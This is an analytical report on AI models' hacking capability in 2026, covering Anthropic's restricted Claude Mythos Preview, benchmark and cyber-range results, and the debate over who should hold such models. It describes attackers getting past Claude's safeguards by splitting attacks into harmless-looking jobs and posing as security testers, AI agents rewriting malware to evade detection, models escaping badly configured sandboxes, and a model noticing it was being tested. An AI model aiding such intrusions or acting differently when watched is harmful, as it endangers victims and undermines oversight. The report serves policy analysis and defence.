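# Superhuman AI hacking capability and who should hold it during an arms race

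## What the fear is and what can be restricted

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read code, find its security flaws and write programs that exploit them to break into systems. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do this better than all but the most skilled humans, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of large technology firms and software maintainers so that they could fix their own products first. OpenAI, a competing American developer, held back one of its own models the same month. Since then companies, governments and researchers have argued over who should have access to such systems, and whether withholding them achieves much while competitors keep building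 them.

The word "superhuman" can mean that a model finds and exploits flaws better than the best human experts, or faster, or more cheaply. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed only that models were becoming competitive with the best humans in skill. It described a bigger change in the cost, effort and expertise an attack requires. Anthropic sells access to these models, so its claims need outside checks. Nolan's *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026) reported that some analysts took the limited release for marketing.

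### From a flaw to a break-in

An attack on software starts from a vulnerability, a flaw in a program or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should not allow. Suppose a company sells a program that hospitals use to exchange scans. In 2014, a programmer at the company writes the code that receives a file and copies the file's name into a stretch of memory with room for 256 characters. The code never checks the name's length, but for years this does no harm because no real file has a name that long.

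An attacker who notices this can send a file whose name is several hundred characters long. The extra characters overflow into neighbouring memory, where the program keeps the address of the instruction it will run next. The attacker can choose the characters so that they replace that address and make the hospital's server run the attacker's instructions. Working code that does this is called an exploit.

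It rarely gives full control by itself. The scan program may have few rights on the machine, and modern operating systems have protections against this trick, so the attacker needs a second flaw to become administrator and perhaps another to get past the protections. The attacker can then go after the passwords stored on the server, the other machines on the network, and the patient records, which they can copy or encrypt for ransom. Chaining these steps together is the difficult part. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's greatest worry from its internal tests was that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into partial exploits and combine those into complete attacks.

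A defender does much of the same work as an attacker. The company's own security team would read the same code, suspect the same missing check and send the same overlong name to see what happens, because a report without a demonstration may be a false alarm. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic put the model in an isolated environment with a program and its source code, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. A successful run ended with a bug report, a demonstration exploit and instructions for reproducing the result, which a maintainer and an attacker would both need.

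According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic had not trained the model for hacking. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at fixing vulnerabilities. Because of this dual-use problem, developers argue much more about access than about removing the skill.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

Suppose a criminal finds the hospital flaw first. The flaw is then a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about and hasn't fixed. The criminal can use it against every hospital that runs the program, or sell it. Aybars Tuncdogan's guest commentary for RUSI, *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, reports that zero-day exploits for web browsers cost between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars. It also cites research by the think tank RAND, which found that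 zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. The attacker gains most from this long period of secrecy. Systems remain exposed even after somebody notices an attack. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 before a patch, or fix, exists.

Now suppose the company or a friendly researcher finds the flaw first. The researcher reports it privately, and the company writes a patch while attackers don't know about the flaw. Defenders gain most during this period, which is deliberately short. Anthropic, for example, has committed to publishing details of the flaws Mythos finds no later than 135 days after reporting them.

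Releasing the patch helps attackers for a while, because anyone can compare the old version of the program with the new one, see the added length check and work out what was missing. A hospital that has not installed the patch is easier to attack than it was the day before. Mosk notes from earlier research that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) put the gap between disclosure and exploitation at days in its May 2025 forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, and expected AI to shorten it further.

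A patch protects only the machines on which somebody installs it. A hospital has to test the new version with its scanners and find a night when it can restart the server. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University considers installation the real bottleneck. He observes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that writing patches has historically not been the main difficulty and that installing them often takes much longer. A fault in a chip may have no software fix, or only one that slows the machine more than its owner will accept, and old devices may get no patches at all once their makers stop supporting them. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale across critical national infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

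### Many weak attackers, or one dominant state

A shortage of skilled attackers used to limit the damage from hacking. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that a sophisticated exploit took deep expertise and manual work, so attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or ran crude automated tools against thousands. In its strongest form, the fear is that AI will remove this trade-off. Skills once limited to a few states and experts would become cheap, fast to use and available to anyone, and every badly defended organisation could face an attack built specifically for it.

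Some evidence supports this. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview overnight to find a way into a program and had a complete, working exploit by morning. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned business leaders that the timeline was months rather than years (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). Official forecasts had already proved too slow. In 2025 the NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027. By spring 2026 Mythos Preview had completed a simulated one from start to finish, though on a test network with no active defenders.

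The fear combines two separate worries. One is that many weak actors, such as criminals, political activists and terrorists, will become strong. Lohn writes that terrorists have so far lacked the skill for damaging cyber attacks, and that they may not share the reluctance to cause disasters that even criminals and rogue states have shown. The remedies are to keep capable models out of most hands, to filter what ordinary users can get from them, and to help the hospitals and water companies that cannot afford good security staff.

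In the other, one strong state becomes dominant. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, and Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, discussed this case in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*. Buchanan expected a state with such a model to operate quietly. It would use flaws that nobody else knew of to enter foreign networks, stay there, collect information and prepare positions for later use. Sulmeyer described success in cyberspace as a race between attackers exploiting a flaw and defenders finding it, fixing it and distributing the fix. If only the attacker knows about the flaw, he said, the attacker can exploit it almost freely.

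Filters on a public chatbot do nothing about a government that has the unfiltered model. Its likely targets are safer if they have comparable tools and if somebody else finds and repairs the flaws the government relies on. Spreading the tools this way conflicts with restricting access, which keeps criminals weak but also increases the advantage of any state that still has it.

### Which side automated flaw-finding favours

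How bad either outcome gets depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether the same effort achieves more in attack or in defence. The idea comes from the study of conventional war, where a rule of thumb is that an invader needs three soldiers for every defender. Lohn doubts that cyberspace has a single balance, because the result can differ depending on whether it is measured by, for example, money spent, damage done or political pressure. He collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and concluded that AI would strengthen some arguments on each side and weaken others.

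How much patching protects a program depends heavily on how many flaws it contains, which nobody knows. Suppose a program has N flaws, defenders find and fix D of them, and a share p of machines installs the fixes. An attacker who finds one of the N flaws at random and tries it on a random machine succeeds with probability 1 − p × D/N. If N is 100, D is 80 and every machine is up to date, the attacker succeeds 20 percent of the time. If only half the machines install the fixes, that rises to 60 percent. If the program has 10,000 flaws, the same 80 fixes leave the attacker with a success rate above 99 percent, even when every machine is up to date.

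Lohn thinks flaws are "probably not infinite", but says the rate at which humans find them is consistent with an infinite supply. If AI makes undiscovered flaws plentiful, he expects attackers to benefit more than defenders. The calculation also understates the risk to organisations that patch slowly, since real attackers do not pick at random but read published patches and look for machines without them. However, two parties with similar models will probably find many of the same flaws, so whichever searches first has an advantage.

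Defenders have further advantages. They can give a model their complete source code and as much computing power as they like, while an intruder often has to work in secret with whatever is available on the victim's network. They can disconnect a system they cannot protect. With enough progress, they may be able to write software and prove mathematically that it is secure. Fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes, offer a precedent. When they came into large-scale use, people worried that they would help attackers find more flaws. Carlini and colleagues concede that this happened, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. The researchers expect language models to go the same way eventually, after a transition that "may be tumultuous".

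The argument that attackers have the advantage rests mostly on how slowly people work. A defender's tool has to be reliable, because a faulty one can shut down a hospital, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers face no such constraint. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), models can produce plausible but false bug reports in seconds, and experts then spend hours or days reviewing them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. The company later said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would steadily shift its support from finding vulnerabilities towards disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patched software.

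Mosk offers early evidence of how this works in practice. He compared public records of vulnerabilities at the large American firms in Project Glasswing with those at Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the excluded firms, those with access more than doubled their disclosures, and they took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent before the launch. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share would have fallen simply because disclosures rose. Mosk's interpretation is that the firms reached dangerous flaws before attackers did, but they may instead have found many flaws that no attacker would have bothered to exploit. His data also do not show whether users installed the vendors' fixes.

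### Four things to restrict

People who call for "restricting" these models may want to limit any of four things: building a capable model, releasing its weights, using it without safeguards, or sharing the flaws it finds. A rival who refuses to join weakens each of these restrictions to a different degree.

A restriction on building the capability has the most serious problems. AI models gain hacking skill as they gain general coding skill, so a ban would have to cover nearly every strong AI model. If even one country with enough money and computer chips refused to take part, it would have the capability, while the countries that abstained would have given up a means of defence as well as attack.

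The weights are the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. If a rival builds a comparable model and keeps it private, the restriction still keeps the capability from criminals. But once any developer publishes a comparable model, the restriction no longer keeps the capability from anyone, because no one can recall the copies. The restriction can therefore only provide lead time, the months between a capability appearing in a restricted model and a comparable model becoming freely available.

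Safeguards are the refusals, automatic filters and monitoring that stop a model from serving dangerous requests. A company that runs a model on its own computers can choose its customers, block requests and keep logs. It can also offer differential access, which gives some users more capability than others, usually starting with defenders. These measures become less effective as the models offered by less scrupulous providers improve. Nolan reports that the security firm AISLE got freely downloadable models to detect several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, although AISLE had first pointed the models to the relevant code. Lohn sees some room for agreement even between hostile countries, for instance on refusing service to terrorists.

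Restrictions on sharing details of software flaws depend least on a rival's consent. Finders normally tell only the maintainer until a patch is ready, and once users have installed it, the rival can't use the flaw against them. Before then, secrecy protects users only as long as the rival doesn't find the flaw itself. If a rival's model is likely to find it next month, waiting three months for a patch is dangerous, and a government that keeps the flaw secret for spying leaves its own hospitals open to attack.

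### Who could hold such a model

A holder is a party that can use a model's attack capability without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. The proposals cover five candidates, each with a serious argument in its favor.

- The developers have the model anyway, and by keeping it on their own machines they can watch how people use it and cut off anyone who abuses it.
- Vetted defenders, such as the makers of operating systems and browsers, can repair what they find, and one of their patches can protect millions of machines.
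- One government would answer to voters for its decisions, whereas Nolan quotes a Wharton researcher, Jonathan Iwry, on how much now depends on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public".
- Allied governments need access because a country whose enemies attack with frontier models, and whose own defenders another state can cut off from them, is badly exposed, an argument that *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) develops.
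- Everyone should have access, say some security experts and open-source developers, because then every defender could search for flaws, including those whom a company's list of partners leaves out.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie call for funded access to Mythos for academic researchers and for specialists in fields such as medical devices and industrial control systems, but not for general release. They think an attacker with the right expertise in such a field could use Mythos to probe equipment that Anthropic's own engineers do not know how to audit.

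## How capable the models are in tests

Anthropic justified holding back Claude Mythos Preview by citing flaws the model had found in programs that experts had been checking for decades. The oldest, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, which has a reputation for security and is often used on firewalls and routers. Carlini and colleagues, who tested the model for Anthropic, also describe a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in the file-sharing service of FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gives an outsider full control of the server without a password.

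Only the FreeBSD case went all the way from discovery to takeover. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not control it, and Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. They also report a flaw in the kind of program that cloud companies use to keep customers' workloads apart, but Mythos Preview failed to produce a working exploit for it.

The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The FFmpeg search cost roughly $10,000, and one Linux exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

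Anthropic's larger claim, that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, depends on extrapolation. By April human reviewers had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that by late May 2026 the model had found 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8 percent. But Anthropic sends reviewers the findings that look most severe, so the remaining 21,119 may well be of lower quality. The model did worse on some software. According to AISLE, a security firm that sells a competing product, Mythos reported five issues in curl, a data-transfer tool that almost every connected device uses, and only one was a real vulnerability, of low severity.

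Most of the flaws that Anthropic described in detail are memory errors, like the overlong file name in the hospital example. Carlini and colleagues chose these errors partly because an automatic tool can confirm them, which removes nearly all false alarms. No such tool can detect mistakes in a program's logic, such as a payroll program showing employees each other's salaries, so the accuracy figures may not apply to them.

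### The Firefox exploit test

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 72.4 percent of its attempts to exploit the Firefox browser, but the test was narrow. According to the system card, the company's published account of the model's abilities and risks, testers gave the model 50 groups of crashes in Firefox 147. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found these crashes, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had already fixed the flaws behind them in the next version. In each run, the model started from one group and had to copy a secret file, which it could do only by getting the program to run code the model supplied. The model had five runs for each group, or 250 in total. It gained full control in 181 of them, the reported 72.4 percent, and partial control in another 29.

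The test therefore covers only the step from a known flaw to an exploit. Sceptics pointed out that most of the successes came from the same two flaws. Anthropic had reported in the system card that almost every successful run relied on this pair, even when the model had started from a different crash. The company then removed the two flaws and repeated the test. *Firefox 147*, a transcription of the system card's charts, gives the results as percentages of runs.

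| Model | Partial or full control, all flaws | Full control, all flaws | Partial or full control, two flaws removed | Full control, two flaws removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4 | about 0 | 12.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2 | 0.8 | 7.6 | about 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.0 | 72.4 | 85.2 | 4.4 |

Without the two easily exploitable flaws, Mythos Preview's rate of full control fell from 72.4 to 4.4 percent. The higher figure roughly measures how often the model can pick out an easily exploitable flaw from a set that contains one and then exploit it, not the share of browser flaws it can exploit. That skill is still useful to an attacker, who may need only one good flaw. The model also reached at least partial control as often as before. Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two flaws, probably because it had wasted effort on them, but it remained far behind Mythos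 Preview.

The other objection is that the testers attacked only a stand-in for the part of Firefox that runs a web page's scripts, without the sandbox, a barrier that isolates a hijacked page from the rest of the browser. Anthropic states this openly in the system card, while Carlini and colleagues put it in a footnote. The missing sandbox matters a good deal because, as Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains, a real attacker generally has to get through one or more layers of sandboxing and then the operating system's protections.

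Carlini and colleagues claim that Mythos Preview once built a complete browser attack that combined four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. They did not name the browser, and they published only a cryptographic fingerprint of a document about the attack, so that they can later prove they had the document in April. They concede that the fingerprint does not prove the document's contents are right.

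Two academic benchmarks from spring 2026 give a better idea of how far the skill extends. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench from 41 repaired flaws in V8, the script engine inside Chrome. The tests leave the engine's own sandbox on. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 of the 41 cases, which in a browser is like taking over one tab. Only one other model gained full control, in two cases and with the help of private tooling. Anthropic ran its own models on the benchmark, but Lee and Brumley checked the results and transcripts. Lee wrote that in one case the model carried out a plan that he and another exploit developer had once discussed and dismissed as too complex.

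ExploitGym is broader, with 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many other open-source projects. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them in the intended way within two hours, against 15 for Opus 4.6, although the testers had switched off several standard protections. Cheng and colleagues give no scores for human experts on either benchmark, so we can't tell from these results how the models compare with people.

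### Recognising a flaw and finding one

The FreeBSD flaw became central to the dispute over whether Mythos Preview was special. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports a test that Fort ran at AISLE. He isolated the function containing the flaw, added some facts about where its input comes from, and asked eight small, cheap models to assess it for security vulnerabilities. All eight recognised the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). Results were uneven on the subtler OpenBSD flaw. One small model reconstructed the whole problem, while another rated the code robust.

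Fort wrote that the test did not show open models discovering and exploiting the flaw from start to finish, but many people took it to mean that anyone could already do what Mythos Preview did. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the small models had received detailed context and hints.

The difference is so large because false alarms can far outnumber real flaws. Suppose an operating system contains 100,000 functions, and ten of them have a serious flaw. A model that flags all ten but also flags half of the sound functions will produce about 50,000 alarms, ten of them real. The same model would score 100 percent on a test that contained only the ten faulty functions. When a model searches a whole code base, its rate of false alarms therefore matters at least as much as its ability to recognise a flaw, and a test on code already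 known to be faulty cannot measure that rate.

A reader named Chase Brower raised this problem after giving the repaired FreeBSD function to the smallest model, which still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested the faulty and repaired versions three times each and published results for six models. All six caught the flaw every time, but only one cleared the repaired code every time, and three reported a vulnerability in it in all three runs. Part of the original perfect score therefore came from models that tended to call the code vulnerable whatever it contained. Fort conceded that his prompt had probably encouraged this.

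Mythos Preview worked from a complete project and a short general instruction, but it had some help from the surrounding system. Carlini and colleagues had the model rank the project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, then started each run on a different file. The model could run the program to check a suspicion, and another copy of the model reviewed each report. Fort argues that arrangements like these account for much of the result, and that a well-designed system could do the same with cheaper models.

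His company, AISLE, followed this up with a simple scanner. *System Over Model* claims that the scanner repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw using very small models, and that small models can search an entire code base without being told where to look. AISLE knew about the flaw when it built the scanner, so the rediscovery is weak evidence. AISLE also reports some new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed, which are stronger evidence. Its price comparison is less convincing because it uses the cost per token, and a cheap model that raises many false alarms can be expensive per confirmed flaw.

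When Fort described the main practical obstacle in the FreeBSD attack to the small models, none of them found the solution that Mythos Preview had used. Several suggested alternatives that he found plausible but did not test. He thinks the gap between Mythos and cheaper models probably lies in building exploits rather than finding flaws, and that it would narrow if the small models had proper tools. Restricting Mythos therefore probably withholds less ability to find flaws than Anthropic's announcement implied. It mostly withholds the ability to turn flaws into attacks without an expert.

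### Mozilla's 271 flaws

Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 of the flaws that Mozilla found in its browser with an early version of Mythos Preview. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* noted that the official security notice credited Claude with only three, and inferred that many of the rest were minor. Mozilla later said the count was low because it groups flaws found by its own staff into collective entries, and that the three credits were for an earlier batch from Anthropic. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

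A high rating means that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw, not that anyone has a working exploit. Mozilla assigns the rating from the type of crash and generally does not test whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, because its engineers would rather spend the time finding and fixing more flaws. Nobody knows how many of the 180 a real attacker could have used. Some would have worked only for an attacker who had already taken over the part of the browser that displays web pages.

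Mozilla fixed between 20 and 30 security flaws in Firefox each month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old, and some had survived years of fuzzing. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* notes that Google's researchers have been finding the same categories of flaw in browsers since 2014, and that the difference is the scale. Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the flaws.

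It is hard to tell how much of this was due to Mythos Preview. Mozilla credits better models and its own improved techniques for directing them equally. It had built a system in which a model writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw, and this system had already found many flaws with Opus 4.6 before Mythos. Earlier attempts with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, in which the models only read the code, had produced too many false alarms to be useful. The April jump came after Mozilla had both a stronger model and a system that could run many searches at once.

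The search also gave rare evidence of a defence working. Several researchers had previously escaped the Firefox sandbox through one type of weakness, and Mozilla had redesigned the browser to block that whole approach. Its engineers saw in the logs that the models had tried the approach many times and that the redesign had stopped them.

Outside Mozilla, maintainers have found it harder to keep up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted more than 3.5 times as many newly published high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026 as in any month before the Mythos announcement. Anthropic (2026) knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had disclosed by early November.

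### A simulated attack on a company

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has tested whether models can carry out a long attack by themselves, which takes more than finding flaws and writing exploits. Its cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a small company's network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over entirely. The institute estimates that human experts would need 20 hours.

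The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, a level at which no model had succeeded before April 2025. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates the equipment of an industrial plant. The institute cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from that failure because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part.

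A month later the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the same model. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the newer version's rise from three completions of "The Last Ones" to six might be partly luck. The first completion of "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that it had improved. GPT-5.5's results show that a competitor had a model in the same class within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute agrees with Anthropic that such abilities are a by-product of general progress. If so, other developers should expect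 their models to gain them too.

### How quickly the attacks get longer

To measure the trend, the institute uses a separate set of shorter hacking tasks. It rates each task by the time a human expert would need, and calculates the length of the longest task a model can complete 80 percent of the time. This length is called the model's time horizon, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. After a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes at the slower rate and to just over an hour and a half at the faster one.

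Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above even the faster trend. We can't tell how far above, because the test has too few tasks that are hard enough for them. Only six tasks are eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The AI Security Institute doesn't know whether the two models' results are an isolated jump or the start of a still faster trend.

The estimate has other weak points. The institute timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new models. This limit makes the models look weaker than they are, since the newest ones do much better with more tokens. On the simulated networks, the institute allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. The overall direction seems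 solid, though. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out, and data from METR, a non-profit that measures AI progress on software tasks, give 4.2 months.

Anthropic's later models improved more gradually at exploits. Anthropic described Mythos 5, from June 2026, as "only modestly above" Mythos Preview in skills such as exploit development. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives ExploitBench scores of 78 percent for Mythos 5, 69 percent for Mythos Preview and 40 percent for Opus 4.8. These scores probably include credit for partial exploits, since Mythos Preview gained full control in only about half of cases.

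Anthropic reported testing Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, on whether it could rediscover 1,829 vulnerabilities from the public record. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, the model found 89.6 percent. Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3 percent, only about 150 fewer vulnerabilities.

Tests on published flaws are weaker evidence because a model may have read about the flaws in training. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published instructions, so they preferred to test on unknown flaws. The evidence for Mythos 5.2 on unknown flaws is thinner but more impressive. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla told Help Net Security that it had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery results on Firefox, even though earlier rounds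 had left fewer and subtler flaws to find. Anthropic also cites an unnamed security firm as saying that every other leading model the firm tried had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found.

### Defenders, alarms and second chances

The simulated networks had no defenders and little or no security software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but the Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It is now building simulated networks with monitoring and active responses.

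Because the tests lack alarms, the same success rate means different things for different attackers. If a model succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10, a criminal gang can use it against ten similar companies and expect to break into three, and it hardly matters which. An intelligence service that wants to break into one particular ministry may get only one attempt, because a failure alerts the staff, who can then close the hole and look for other intrusions. Its chance of success is 3 in 10 at best, and lower if the ministry has competent defenders. These tests are therefore more relevant to the fear of many weak attackers than to the fear of a dominant state, which would need stealth and reliability.

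Direct evidence on harder targets is mixed. Anthropic reported in the Mythos Preview system card that, before release, an outside tester put an early version in a correctly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches, and the model found no new way out. In a badly configured sandbox, it was very good at escaping through known weaknesses. The systems at many hospitals and small companies are more like the badly configured sandbox.

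Tests also lack real consequences. A failed attempt in a test costs a few dollars of computing time, while a failed exploit on a live system can crash it and expose the attacker. Cheng and colleagues note that buyers of exploits value stability for this reason. In one ExploitBench case, Mythos Preview produced an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known ones worked only some of the time. A newer problem is that models may detect that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 stated this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic admits that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

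### Where the word "superhuman" fits

The evidence that the models are superhuman is strongest in the search for memory errors in source code. They are superhuman in speed there, and very probably in cost, given what Mozilla fixed in a single month and what a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost. It is less clear whether they are better than the best experts. Mozilla believes an elite researcher could have found any one of the flaws, but no researcher had time to read everything as closely, so the models' advantage seems to be thoroughness rather than deeper insight.

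Mythos Preview is better described as "expert-level and very fast" than as "superhuman" at turning known flaws into exploits. When it succeeds, it is faster than people. Carlini and colleagues say this work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks for each flaw. Lee's account of the plan he had dismissed suggests that the model can sometimes match or exceed experts in skill too, but it failed on most of ExploitGym with protections switched off.

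The case for calling models superhuman is even weaker when they have to run a whole attack. They finished a 20-hour exercise in 3 to 6 attempts out of 10, on a small network that nobody defended, which is roughly what one would hope for from a competent professional. Unlike a professional, a model can be copied, which gives an attacker an advantage. None of these tests shows that models are superhuman in any sense against a network with alert defenders.

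## Attacks already made with AI

By November 2026, spies, criminals and at least one lone activist had used AI models to break into companies and government agencies. The public cases show that AI lets small groups attack more targets in less time, but not that it has given attackers the overwhelming power many people fear. Most of the attackers used ordinary commercial or freely downloadable models, and they usually got in through stolen passwords, phishing and flaws that already had patches. Nearly all the evidence comes from governments or from companies that sell AI models or security products.

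### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, a program that lets the Claude model run commands and work through long tasks on a computer. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

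A human operator began by entering a target. The group's own software then split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless alone, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the target's network. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person took five to twenty minutes to decide what to steal.

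Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. This is weaker evidence of autonomy than it seems, because the percentage depends on what one counts. An ordinary network scanner can try thousands of connections after a single command, so it also does almost all the work if one counts actions. People chose GTG-1002's targets, built its software and approved the important steps. They also had to check Claude's results, because it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as major discoveries. But Claude also read stolen data and picked out what a spy would want with little help, which no scanner can do.

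Outsiders could check very little of this because Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other investigators could have compared with their own records. Some researchers urged caution for this reason, according to AI CERTs, a training company. The group relied mostly on free, standard hacking tools. Anthropic concluded from this that others could soon copy the method, but it also means that the campaign required no technique that would be beyond a competent human team.

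GTG-1002 is poor evidence for the fear that one state will dominate. The group used a model from Anthropic, an American company, so Anthropic could watch the operation. It closed the group's accounts as it found them over ten days.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more worrying case, whose operators it links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with Russian state espionage. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole mail from at least eight. They also took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. When a security product recognised their malware, AI agents (models that carry out many-step tasks by themselves) rewrote it until the product no longer recognised it.

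Normally, when defenders learn to recognise a piece of malware, the attacker has to spend time and money replacing it. Anthropic thinks attackers can now replace it faster than defenders update their products, "at least in theory". This case has some outside support, because Microsoft had already described the group's method of attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic also published technical traces this time.

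### What criminals gained

The best-documented criminal case came to light because a ransomware gang called Aur0ra left a server open to the internet. The security company Gambit Security found 28 chat sessions on it between the gang and Cursor, a coding assistant that now belongs to SpaceX. Gambit says the assistant was running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The logs run from 8 April to 21 May 2026. Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals hacked 7 firms using SpaceX's Cursor AI* used them to identify six of the seven victims, including a Belgian maker of cleaning products, a German maker of garage doors and a title insurance company in Louisiana.

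The agent carried out hundreds of operations for the gang, such as stealing passwords and taking over important accounts. Gambit's Eyal Sela estimated that it made the hackers 30 to 50 percent faster, which is useful to a gang but a much smaller change than people fear. Reuters could not establish how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins, or whether each one led to theft and extortion. Mediasat's *Хакеры использовали ИИ-агента Cursor от SpaceX, чтобы взломать семь компаний* (2026) adds that another security firm, CloudSek, found at least 20 Aur0ra victims, but nobody could tell how many of them the gang had attacked with AI.

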